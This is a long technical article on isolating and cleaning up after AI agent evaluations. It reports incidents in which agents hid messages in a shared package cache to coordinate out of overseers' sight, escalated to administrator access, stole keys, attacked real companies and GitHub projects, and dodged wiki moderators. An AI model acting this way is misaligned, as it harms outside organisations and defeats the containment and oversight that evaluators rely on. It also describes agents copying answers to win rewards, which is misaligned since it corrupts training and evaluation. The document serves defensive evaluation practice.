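| 5 | Delete volumes, snapshots, backups, cached image layers and logs that nobody needs to keep | A list of deleted copies, and an expiry date for each one that remains |
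| 6 | Destroy the run's encryption keys, or sanitize the drives | The key service's record of destruction, or a certificate with the drive's serial number, method, tool, date and operator |
| 7 | Restart the model server if it held sensitive prompts, and clear the GPU | The old process's end time and the GPU's reset or clearing status |
| 8 | Rebuild the host if the agent may have compromised it | The new image's digest, the firmware versions and the fix for the original flaw |
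| 9 | Repeat the inventory after the longest expected delay for queued jobs and deletions | A comparison with the first inventory and an explanation of every difference |

The inventory comes first because deleting a sandbox may also delete the only record of what it created. Revoking credentials before deleting resources prevents a leftover program from using those credentials to create more resources. Operators should use their own credentials for the cleanup, since the run's credentials will no longer work.

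Destroying keys is irreversible, so it comes late in the process. Someone should first confirm that the evidence archive is complete and can be read without those keys. The archive needs its own key and deletion date.

Most of this evidence shows only that a system reported success, not that the data is gone. Researchers have designed proofs of erasure that give more direct evidence for some devices. For an ordinary coding test, the harness can perform the relevant steps automatically and save their results with the score. If a step fails, the harness should keep the affected host, GPU or account out of use until an operator finishes the cleanup.

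## Shared services that outlive the sandbox

If sandboxes share a package server, runs can remain connected even after evaluators destroy every sandbox correctly. The server keeps running, and one agent may find changes that another made to it. If agents can change a shared service even slightly, they can use it to store information that outlasts their containers and to send each other messages.

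### How a package cache carries messages

A package server supplies software libraries to sandboxes that have no internet connection. Many of these servers are also caches. When an agent requests a library that the server doesn't have, the server downloads it from the internet, passes it on and keeps a copy for the next request. An agent can therefore change what is stored on the server just by requesting to read something.

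The presence or absence of one cached entry carries one bit of information. An entry whose name the agent can choose carries far more. A name of L characters, each drawn from an alphabet of k symbols, can carry

L × log₂ k bits,

so a 200-character name using 64 symbols holds 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. OpenAI's agents sent each other whole files this way in July 2026. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files that agents had split across 1,048,169 entries, about 180 entries per file, and could decode 4,489 of them.

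Agents wrote most of their messages as the names of directories. They also put text in the property fields attached to cached entries, and requested nonexistent discussion pages because the server stored the names they made up. An operator who searched only the contents of stored files would have missed all of these messages. Agents needed no more permission to create the directories than to install a package.

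Ordinary use of a cache also reveals what other runs have fetched. Before any deliberate communication, some of OpenAI's agents saw the fetched paths in the cache and concluded that other agents were working in parallel. Such a list can also give away part of a solution, for example if it shows which version of a faulty library another agent downloaded. Hiding the list helps, but an agent can still guess a library's name and time the response, since a cached library usually arrives faster. This is one of the covert channels Lampson described.

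OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when an agent stored a note for its own later use or tested what a system would accept. Other agents found the note and inferred that they could use the same place to collaborate. The server stores private notes and messages as the same type of data, so checking the data type cannot enforce a rule against messages.

In one case from July, an agent had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours after that agent started the main message board, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget asked for its notes. The first agent posted a compressed file of its findings, and the second decided that it didn't need to repeat an inspection of some source code. The second agent went on to direct the work of hundreds of agents. Its container was new, but its run was not clean, because the earlier run had changed what it did.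 Agents also backed up their notes to the board so that the notes would survive container resets.

### From a stray file to an outage

An agent wrote the first known file to OpenAI's package server on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, another agent incidentally wrote a file there while trying to reach online documents it needed for a spreadsheet task. The first message followed on 12 May, when an agent in a training run was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own.

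The agents could post messages without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same login for installing packages, and that login also allowed them to write. According to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), agents running different models and taking different evaluations could all reach the board. Cleaning up after any one evaluation would therefore have left the other evaluations' messages in place.

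On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. On 17 June, agents exchanged messages on a second instance of the package server. On 26 June, agents in the ExploitGym evaluation found a flaw in how the server renewed access tokens and used it to turn the shared login into administrator access. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. They also installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. Like the messages, the accounts and add-ons could outlive the runs that created them.

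OpenAI staff investigated an alert on 27 June but let the evaluation continue. Late on 4 July, the agents generated so much activity that the server went out of service.

### The cleanup of 5 and 6 July

Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, after noticing unusual activity during the recovery. They found an unauthorised account, repositories (storage areas on the server) that nobody at OpenAI had approved, and the add-ons. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI stopped giving the shared login to new sandboxes, blocked the server functions that contained the token flaw and limited the kinds of request agents could make.

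At 12:56 that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server had failed. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server at 00:06 on 8 July. At 16:01 that day, about 63 hours after the rebuild, an agent created a directory that OpenAI counts as the first entry on a new message board. Wijk and colleagues found agents communicating through invented page names by about 17:00, and date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. The agent that posted this message had discovered roughly seven hours earlier that it could create directories, and had made some as tests, so OpenAI's time may refer to one of those tests.

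The 63-hour figure is also an overestimate of how long the agents needed, because OpenAI had paused some evaluations for part of that time. The earliest runs in Wijk and colleagues' transcripts began at about 21:00 on 7 July, 19 hours before the first directory.

Three hours after the main board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, not counting files. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The board's 1.2 million entries were a small part of the roughly 20 million in that area of the cache. Most of the others also came from attempts to cheat on cyber tasks, and Wijk and colleagues' initial inspection suggested that fewer than 5% came from ordinary package use. Anyone who had looked at a random sample of the cache that week would probably have noticed something wrong.

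The cleanup removed the old messages, the shared login and one known flaw, but agents could still write to the server. The new board used requests that required no login, so revoking credentials did not affect it. OpenAI describes the loss of the first board as a side effect of rebuilding the server. The leaders of the response were unaware of the board or its importance, so they had little reason to check whether one sandbox could leave something for another.

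Casheekar and Tangirala warn that restoring shared state protects later runs only once unfinished operations, such as a delayed write from an earlier run, can no longer bring the old state back. At OpenAI, new runs were enough to bring the board back, because agents were again stuck on very difficult tasks and had somewhere to write. Rebuilding the server also could not remove anything learned by the model behind most of the activity, which had been training while the first board was in use.

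### The key left in the cache

On 13 July, agents used another flaw to run code on the rebuilt server and copied the signing key for its administrator tokens. The key material stayed in the openly readable cache, and on 19 July agents in a separate run used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted. A search for malicious software could therefore have found nothing while the agents were still able to get back in.

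These agents ran on a different internal model from the one that had done most of the earlier work. It belonged to the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The leftover files were therefore useful to agents whose model had not been involved in stealing the key. Agents that found the message board after 13 July also adopted a message-signing method that earlier agents had invented to prevent impersonation.

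Wiping the cache every night would have removed the files before 19 July, but OpenAI would still have had to replace the key because the agents had also sent it to an outside site. By the afternoon of 19 July, replacing the key would not have been enough, since the secrets that agents read that day included the package server's master keys.

### The removals of 20 July

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and terminated six pods. They also closed two routes that agents had used to gain control of systems. One administrator account existed for about eight hours, from 16:48 on 19 July until responders deleted it at 00:55 the next day.

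Removals like these cover only what responders have found. OpenAI therefore also reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised and began fully rebuilding the affected cluster, its managed Kubernetes environment, a database and the storage systems. It removed the package server from the sandboxes' environment and required all sandboxes to run in microVMs, at first with no outgoing network access. It also deleted private network links to its web cache, a service that fetches internet pages for sandboxes, and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers, which agents had set up the day before.

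| What could carry over | Cleanup of 5–6 July | Cleanup from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | OpenAI blocked the token flaw, but agents found others | OpenAI closed two more routes, then put the server out of the sandboxes' reach |
| Messages and files | The new server started with an empty cache | Responders disabled 311 repositories and began rebuilding the storage |
| Credentials and accounts | Responders revoked agents' credentials and withdrew the shared login, but some requests needed no login | Responders removed 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding the systems around the server |
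| Ability to write | Agents could still create entries | Agents lost it when OpenAI removed the server |

Both cleanups included a rebuild, but the first replaced the server with another that did the same job for the same sandboxes. An empty cache protects the next run only from old content. If many runs then start at once, as they did on 7 July, they can influence each other before the next cleanup. Evaluators therefore need to separate simultaneous runs as well as successive ones.

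### Ways to separate runs

**Separate credentials and namespaces.** The server gives each run its own login and storage area (a namespace) and refuses access to any other. This is usually the easiest change, but it works only if the server rejects all requests without a login, including requests to list entries or create directories. The namespaces also have to cover cached downloads, search results and properties. Wijk and colleagues understood that Artifactory was not explicitly designed to keep different users' activity isolated, so separate logins alone might not have prevented agents from seeing each other's entries. An agent that gains administrator access can still reach other runs' namespaces.

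A **read-only mirror** holds copies of the packages that tasks are likely to need. Evaluators choose the packages, lock their versions and load them before the first run. The mirror must return an error when a package is missing. If it fetches the package instead, it acts as a cache, and one agent's requests can change what other agents see. Evaluators can log failed requests where agents can't access them and add suitable packages between rounds, so that every run in a round has the same packages available.

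If a mirror has too few packages, an agent may fail because it lacks an ordinary library, and that failure is weak evidence about its ability. OpenAI also found that its models were especially likely to probe their environment when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. The mirror server may also have flaws, so evaluators should regularly rebuild it from a trusted copy.

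**A separate service for each run.** The harness starts a package server along with the sandbox, on a network that no other sandbox can reach, and destroys both when the run ends. An agent can then write any data to the server, or even take it over, without leaving anything there for another run. Copying a complete 50-gigabyte package collection for each of 10,000 parallel runs would take 500 terabytes of storage. If all the servers read the same fixed collection and each has one gigabyte of its own for changes, the total falls to about 10 terabytes.

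Giving each run its own package server does not isolate the runs if all the servers fetch missing packages through one shared cache. Evaluators can instead load every package in advance, as with a mirror, or give each run its own connection to an approved source. They also have to consider the host machine, because an agent that escapes onto a shared host may reach other runs' servers.

Evaluators can do without a package server by putting the necessary packages in the sandbox's image and blocking network access. Agents then can't exploit flaws in the server's software to leave data there. This approach suits tasks with known requirements, such as repairing one project with a fixed set of libraries, but is poorly suited to testing whether an agent can choose and install its own tools. Any other service that sandboxes share, such as a web cache or a test database, could still carry data between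 them.

For most coding tests, a complete image or a fixed mirror is probably enough. In a test of hacking ability, evaluators should expect agents to attack the server, so it is safer to give each run its own server or provide none. Separate credentials help in either case, but they are a weak barrier on their own.

Runs that have used the same shared service are not independent, even after its contents are deleted, so the analysis has to account for the connection between them.

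### OpenAI's later design

OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited way for models to execute code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. It designed its new research sandboxes on the assumption that an agent may compromise any single sandbox, service or machine. High-risk workloads and those running untrusted code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two independent sets of network controls surround these sandboxes, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so a mistake in one set should not be enough to let an agent out.

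The design also includes technical controls meant to stop high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another system, and to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach. It is also adding decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and developing tools that use its own models to check regularly for weaknesses. Regular tests are important because the rebuilt package server passed an early test on 6 July and failed within two days.

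Some workflows can still use a service that supplies cached internet pages. Evaluators would have to separate runs within that service too, because a page fetched for one agent could otherwise pass information to another.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the July incident, calls a sole focus on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that evaluators can harden a sandbox, but in six months the agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motives they will try their hardest to find holes. She wants laboratories, researchers and governments to agree on minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests.

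The July incident supports her emphasis on motives. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Removing broken tasks, or training agents to stop and report them, would give agents one less reason to look for other routes. OpenAI is expanding this kind of training. It also found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. However, evaluators may not want those restraints when they are measuring a model's full hacking ability, which is the kind of test that most exposes a shared service.

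Cotra's argument is strongest against barriers that depend on flawless software, such as namespaces on a shared server. It is weaker against removing the server, because even a more capable agent cannot write to a service that no longer exists. Separation would still be necessary if agents had better motives, because even a perfectly honest agent changes a shared cache whenever it installs a package the cache does not already contain.

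## What agents leave on the public internet and in other organisations' systems

Resetting a test environment affects only the systems that the evaluator controls, such as a sandbox or a package server. It doesn't remove a GitHub account that an agent opened or a file that an agent uploaded to another company's storage. The evaluator may not know these exist, since the only trace may be one command in a transcript with hundreds of steps. After finding them, the evaluator usually has to ask somebody else to remove them, and by then other people or agents may have copied a file, installed a program or read a message that the agent left.

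### AISI's agents on GitHub

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to break into machines and retrieve hidden data. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, but AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

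In the most serious run, the agent opened a GitHub account, proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used a second account to vouch for it. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes further details from AISI's technical report. The agent emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and made five file transfers. It also left a fake bot message for the next AI agent, falsely claiming that the change had approval. After someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so anyone looking for leftovers has to check the edit history as well as the current text.

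In a separate run, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its own GitHub credentials so that other agents taking the same test could use them. It later added written instructions, and subsequent agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, to check whether a machine in the range was contacting GitHub for updates. An agent starting in a new virtual machine could therefore still use credentials from an earlier run, even one by a different company's model.

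GPT-5.6 Sol also opened accounts with outside network providers and used a public tunnelling service to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server disappeared when the evaluation ended. The accounts were on the providers' systems, so ending the evaluation could not close them.

AISI notified GitHub before publishing its findings. GitHub suspended the account that the agent had created, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI contacted other affected parties itself. These steps could not recall emails or files that people had already received. One member of the public, who was suspicious, had run the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

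### Open internet access at Irregular

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests run by Irregular, a company that builds and runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. Unlike AISI, the developers had not intended their models to have internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs. In four of these runs, Claude attacked a real company whose domain name matched a fictional target's. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that Claude had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Only the company can restore deleted records, and it needs a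 backup to do so.

In another run, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a security company's malware scanner. The package sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Taking down the package did not invalidate those credentials or undo what it had done on the 15 systems.

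In the remaining run, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident was from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found that its search had missed a set of transcripts. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

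Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the breached company's internal systems. Meta would not give further details (WUWM, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell what the model changed or whether anyone has reversed the changes. A spokesperson for Irregular, quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), attributed the incident to the problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

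Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers chose a fictional company name and, when checking it, missed a little-known real domain with the same name. Internet access was unintentionally open, and models attacked the real site in a handful of runs, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular disabled the evaluation and reviewed its logs. It now plans to recheck names before every run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the evaluators write the test. Domain names ending in .test or .example would avoid the problem because nobody can register them, but they might reveal to the agent that the target is fictional.

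Irregular gave no total number of incidents and argued that the disclosed cases were not materially separate because they came from one scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that a shared cause does not make them a single incident. The distinction matters for cleanup because one configuration change can fix the cause, but every affected organisation has its own credentials to replace and records to check.

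### Outside accounts as storage

OpenAI's agents worked in short-lived sandboxes in July, but they could continue earlier work by storing tools and data elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) identified four accounts, each on a different outside service, that agents had entered with publicly exposed credentials during the Hugging Face incident. Agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. They also used websites for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots.

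According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used the account at Organization 1 from 9 to 13 July to store responses from other services, more credentials and files for further attacks. They also stored material in public datasets on Hugging Face. One run read four files of results from compromised Hugging Face machines without accessing those machines itself. Other runs downloaded and decrypted production secrets that earlier runs had placed in public storage. Deleting the sandbox used for the original intrusion would not have stopped any of this.

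Agents also left changes inside Hugging Face's systems. They created a pod with access to its host's files and enrolled an outside machine in the company's virtual private network (VPN), which gives remote computers access to internal systems. OpenAI could stop its agents from using this access, but Hugging Face had to find and remove the pod and the enrolled machine.

### Wikis and public logs

Agents can also leave material on sites without breaking into them. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents discovered they could write to DSEWiki, a German programming wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the agents' environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. The agents used the wiki to share help on timed web-search tasks.

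A moderator cleaned up the first posts on 2 June, according to Willison's timeline. Starting two weeks later, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ" and posted directions to them. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July. Before asking a site to delete a list of pages, an evaluator should therefore make sure that no agent can still write there.

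Deleted pages may remain readable in a wiki's edit history. Researchers rebuilt DSEWiki's deleted pages from that history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). An agent that could read the history could have done the same.

Even a request to read a page can leave a public record. Fortune (2026) describes a statistics page at Vanderbilt University that showed agents requesting one campus news page tens of thousands of times. Their requests left queries for FBI crime data, along with one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read. If a search engine indexes such a log, a later run could find the queries or the key.

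Fortune also reports that agents edited a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher and left more than 100 messages about one cancer-statistics task on text-sharing sites. Volunteers kept finding more affected sites in September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode. Outsiders could not tell from its earlier disclosures how many sites needed cleaning.

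### External cleanup, step by step

Once the runs have stopped, evaluators can work through the following steps. Urgent warnings should go out before the inventory is complete.

1. List every outside address the agents contacted, every account they opened or entered, and everything they uploaded, changed or sent. Network logs and transcripts are the starting point, followed by the outside services' own records. It also helps to search the web for the agents' usernames and distinctive phrases. About half of the accounts on DSEWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

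2. Warn the owners of any exposed credentials or compromised systems. The warning should include the times, accounts and network addresses involved, so that the owner can search its own logs. Evaluators should send credentials through a secure channel, not in an ordinary email.

3. Ask each owner to replace its credentials and look for accounts or devices that the agents added. Evaluators should not log in with an exposed password to tidy up, even with good intentions, because they have no more permission to use it than the agent had.

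4. Save copies of the leftovers as evidence, then ask whoever controls each system to remove them. OpenAI followed this order with the public files at Organization 1.

5. Notify other people whose data or work the agents affected, such as the users of a breached service or the recipients of a malicious file.

6. Search past runs for similar behaviour, including runs with other models and runs that had nothing to do with hacking.

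7. Repeat the web search without logging in, and check that old credentials no longer work by asking their owners, not by trying them.

Some effects can remain after a successful takedown:

| Leftover | Who can remove or repair it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Account or post | The service that hosts it | Copies saved by other people or agents |
| Wiki page | The wiki's administrator | The edit history and copies under other names |
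| Malicious package | The package registry | Changes to systems that have already run it |
| Stolen credential | The organisation that issued it | Other accounts or devices the agent added |
| Altered or deleted record | The database's owner | Decisions based on the wrong data |
| Email or transferred file | The recipient | Anything the recipient did in response |

Searching past runs is the largest job. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs from its first disclosure. After missing a fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents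 again and no others of similar or greater severity. It could still miss an action that never appeared in a transcript, such as one by a background program.

OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) reports that the search uses nearly 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day. AI systems narrow the results in three rounds before human investigators examine them.

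By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls or impaired its service, or when OpenAI is unsure whether data was meant to be public. A notice does not necessarily mean, then, that an agent compromised a system or saw private information. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the notices also cover what OpenAI calls "agent spam", posts that may alter a site and require cleanup.

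Four of the notified organisations were Australian government agencies. OpenAI's models had accessed their websites without authorisation in June, in one case while researching public spending on skin medicines. OpenAI detected this in mid-August and notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. It found no access to individual medical or criminal records. However, a delay of several weeks would be dangerous if an agent had left a working password in public.

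Agents can leave the evaluator's own data on outside systems. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and that OpenAI had removed users' images from hosting sites. Evaluators therefore need to check both the data they gave the agents and the data the agents took.

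The incidents have also drawn political attention. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning Meta's containment and monitoring. That month, The Record reported that it was unclear whether regulators or law enforcement had opened investigations into the Irregular incidents. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether anyone had notified regulators.

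### Realism and isolation

AISI allowed open internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. Irregular likewise argues that some scenarios are unrealistic without controlled internet access, because real attackers use it. A test that removes resources an attacker would have may underestimate what a model can do.

An agent can get its tools from a fixed mirror instead of the open internet. The internet also contains real people and companies that a human attacker would target, but evaluators cannot let an agent deceive or attack them. Evaluators have to simulate those targets anyway, so open access adds less useful realism than it first appears to. It can also make a test harder to interpret. For example, models at Irregular had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and then encountered real companies.

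For tasks that involve reading, recorded copies of web pages are the safest substitute for live sites because an agent cannot leave anything on the originals. But the copies become outdated and cannot fully reproduce a live service that responds to the agent's actions. A page missing from the copies can also make a task impossible, as can a package missing from a mirror.

A list of approved addresses lets agents use live pages, but it does not restrict what they do on those sites. If AISI had approved GitHub as a source of tools, its agents could still have opened accounts and posted instructions there. A proxy, which relays an agent's web requests, can block logins and uploads, but evaluators would have to test it on every approved site because some sites change or publish data in response to an ordinary read request.

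The number of runs matters as well. If each run independently has probability p of an unsanctioned outside action, the probability of at least one in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An incident can be likely over a whole evaluation even when the risk in each run looks negligible. If each of 10,000 independent runs has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 63%.

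Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a stricter default for outside testers. Cyber evaluations should have no connection except to the model, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. Anthropic considers exceptions after working with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt out-of-scope runs. Prompts should also tell the agent not to access the internet, rather than say it has no access. According to Semafor, Irregular has cut off internet access entirely until it has a new containment process. AISI already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges.

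Evaluators who want to know how much live access matters could run most trials with mirrors and recorded pages, then repeat a few online under constant supervision. If the scores are similar, there is little reason to expose outsiders to the rest of the runs. If the scores differ, the transcripts should show which resource made the difference, and evaluators may be able to add a copy of it to the isolated environment.

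## What the model itself carries forward

One run can affect the next even if evaluators rebuild every machine in between. The agent's software may load notes from the earlier run, the company that serves the model may have stored part of that run, or a developer may have trained the model on it. Training is the hardest of the three to undo because it alone changes the model's weights.

### Notes, profiles and skills

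A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations by itself, so agent programs save text in files and add it to the model's prompt next time. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code loads files named `CLAUDE.md` at the start of every session, while Codex and OpenCode load `AGENTS.md`. Claude Code also reloads notes that the agent wrote for itself. Some of these files belong to the user's general settings, so deleting the project folder does not remove them.

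The program first gives the model only each skill's name and a short description, then loads the full instructions if the model chooses that skill. A leftover skill could therefore have little effect on many runs and then change one whose task matches its description.

Opening a new conversation leaves all these files in place. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) relies on this to test whether an agent keeps a stable identity. The agent answers 32 questions, each in a new conversation, but the conversations share one folder of saved state, so changes made in one carry over to the next. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers reset that state before every answer.

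Saved memory can also give a system its old answers when a test is repeated. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, studied a system that stored its reasoning about each question and retrieved it for similar ones. When they checked one run, all 100 of its questions already had a stored entry. Correcting this lowered the score on one dataset from 0.2949 to 0.2282. At an earlier stage, the system had saved reasoning but never read it. Evaluators therefore need to know what a program loads as well as what it saves.

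### PASB: letting only saved files through

The Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark (PASB), described in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, measures what an agent's own notes do to a later conversation. Sycophancy here means siding with a user's claim instead of judging it independently. Each of the 1,600 tasks works as follows:

1. The harness restores a sandbox from a frozen, clean copy.
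2. A user makes a questionable claim during a five-turn chat.
3. The harness compares the files with the clean copy and records whether the agent saved the claim in a user profile, a memory file or a skill.
4. It deletes the conversation history, temporary tool outputs and runtime cache, but keeps the workspace.
5. A new chat in that workspace asks three neutral questions.
6. The harness discards the sandbox.

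The claim can therefore reach the second chat only through files the agent chose to write. In one task, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as the user's preference. In the next chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients, without mentioning the method, and the agent advises the clients to catalogue every item.

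The researchers tested 16 models with two agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. A judge model scored whether the later answers sided with the claim, relied on it, treated it as fact or extended it. The failure rate, averaged over these four measures, was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The effect also appeared when the later questions came from a different field, with rates of 43.4% and 17.8%.

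The notes probably did not cause the whole difference. The agents decided what to save, and an agent that accepts a claim may be more likely to both save and repeat it. Comparing runs of the same task narrowed the gap from 32.5 to 28.4 points, and comparing runs with the same model and program narrowed it to 25.3.

An experiment with one model, MiniMax-M3, gives further evidence. With Hermes, a strong instruction not to save the claim reduced saving from 22.8% to 14.2% of runs, and failures fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. But if saving a claim adds 32.5 percentage points to the failure rate, less saving would explain only about 3 points of the 6-point drop. The instruction may also have made the agent more cautious, and the notes it still wrote gave the claim less authority.

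Agents often changed a claim as they saved it. In 38.8% of runs the saved version had more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% it no longer attributed the claim to the user. A search for the user's exact words could miss a claim changed in this way.

Newer models saved claims less often, but still failed more often when a claim was saved. In the latest generation of the larger models, the failure rate was 16.8% without a saved claim and 40.8% with one.

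### What the model provider keeps

Providers and harnesses store several things under similar names, and only some of them can change an answer.

| Stored item | What a later run receives | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | Calculations for an identical opening passage | Speed and cost |
| Response cache | An old answer instead of a new one | Content |
| Stored conversation | Earlier messages, if the harness continues the conversation | Content |
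| Account memory | Facts or preferences saved from other conversations | Content |

A model has to process its whole prompt before it can answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a prompt cache keeps the intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt. A later request can reuse them only if it begins with exactly the same text, and the model still generates a new response. The cache therefore gives the later run no new information, because the run's own prompt already contains the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* states that caching does not affect the model's output.

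However, a test's results may include speed and cost. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can shorten the wait for the first output by up to 80% and reduce the cost of input by up to 90%. A second run may look more efficient only because the first filled the cache. If runs have a time limit, faster responses also allow more steps, which could raise the score.

These caches expire on different schedules. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a choice of five minutes or one hour. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* lists 24 hours as the default for newer OpenAI models on Azure, with no option to use the older in-memory setting.

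A response cache is a more serious problem for repeated trials. If a harness sends the same question ten times and the cache returns the first answer for the other nine, the score will be either zero or ten out of ten, based on a single trial. Response caches are useful for rescoring old answers, but evaluators should turn them off when they need new answers.

Some providers store the message history, so the harness sends only an identifier and the newest message. If the harness retries a run with the old identifier, the agent starts in a new sandbox, but its prompt still contains the previous attempt's commands and results.

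### How training preserves the effect of a leftover

In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the weights so that the actions in well-rewarded runs become more likely. A simple version of the update for one run is

Δθ = η(R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where θ is the model's weights, η the step size, R the run's reward and b the average reward of comparable runs. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of action aₜ given everything the agent has seen so far, sₜ. If R is above b, the update favours every action in the run, including opening a file that another run left behind.

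Suppose four runs attempt a task that is too hard for them. Three fail honestly and receive 0, while the fourth copies the answer from a leftover file and receives 1. The average is 0.25, so the copying run has a weight of +0.75 and each honest run has a weight of −0.25. The update makes copying more likely and the honest attempts less likely, and deleting the answer file afterwards does not reverse this.

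OpenAI found rewarded behaviour of this kind after the July 2026 incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. According to OpenAI's technical report, it found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to set a specific time for a post on a simulated social media site, but its tools could not do this. It took control of the machine to change the time, and was also rewarded.

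### Did the message board teach the model?

OpenAI trained several research models in May and June 2026, including the one behind most of the July incident. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but while this model was in training, agents were getting both through the package server and its unintended message board.

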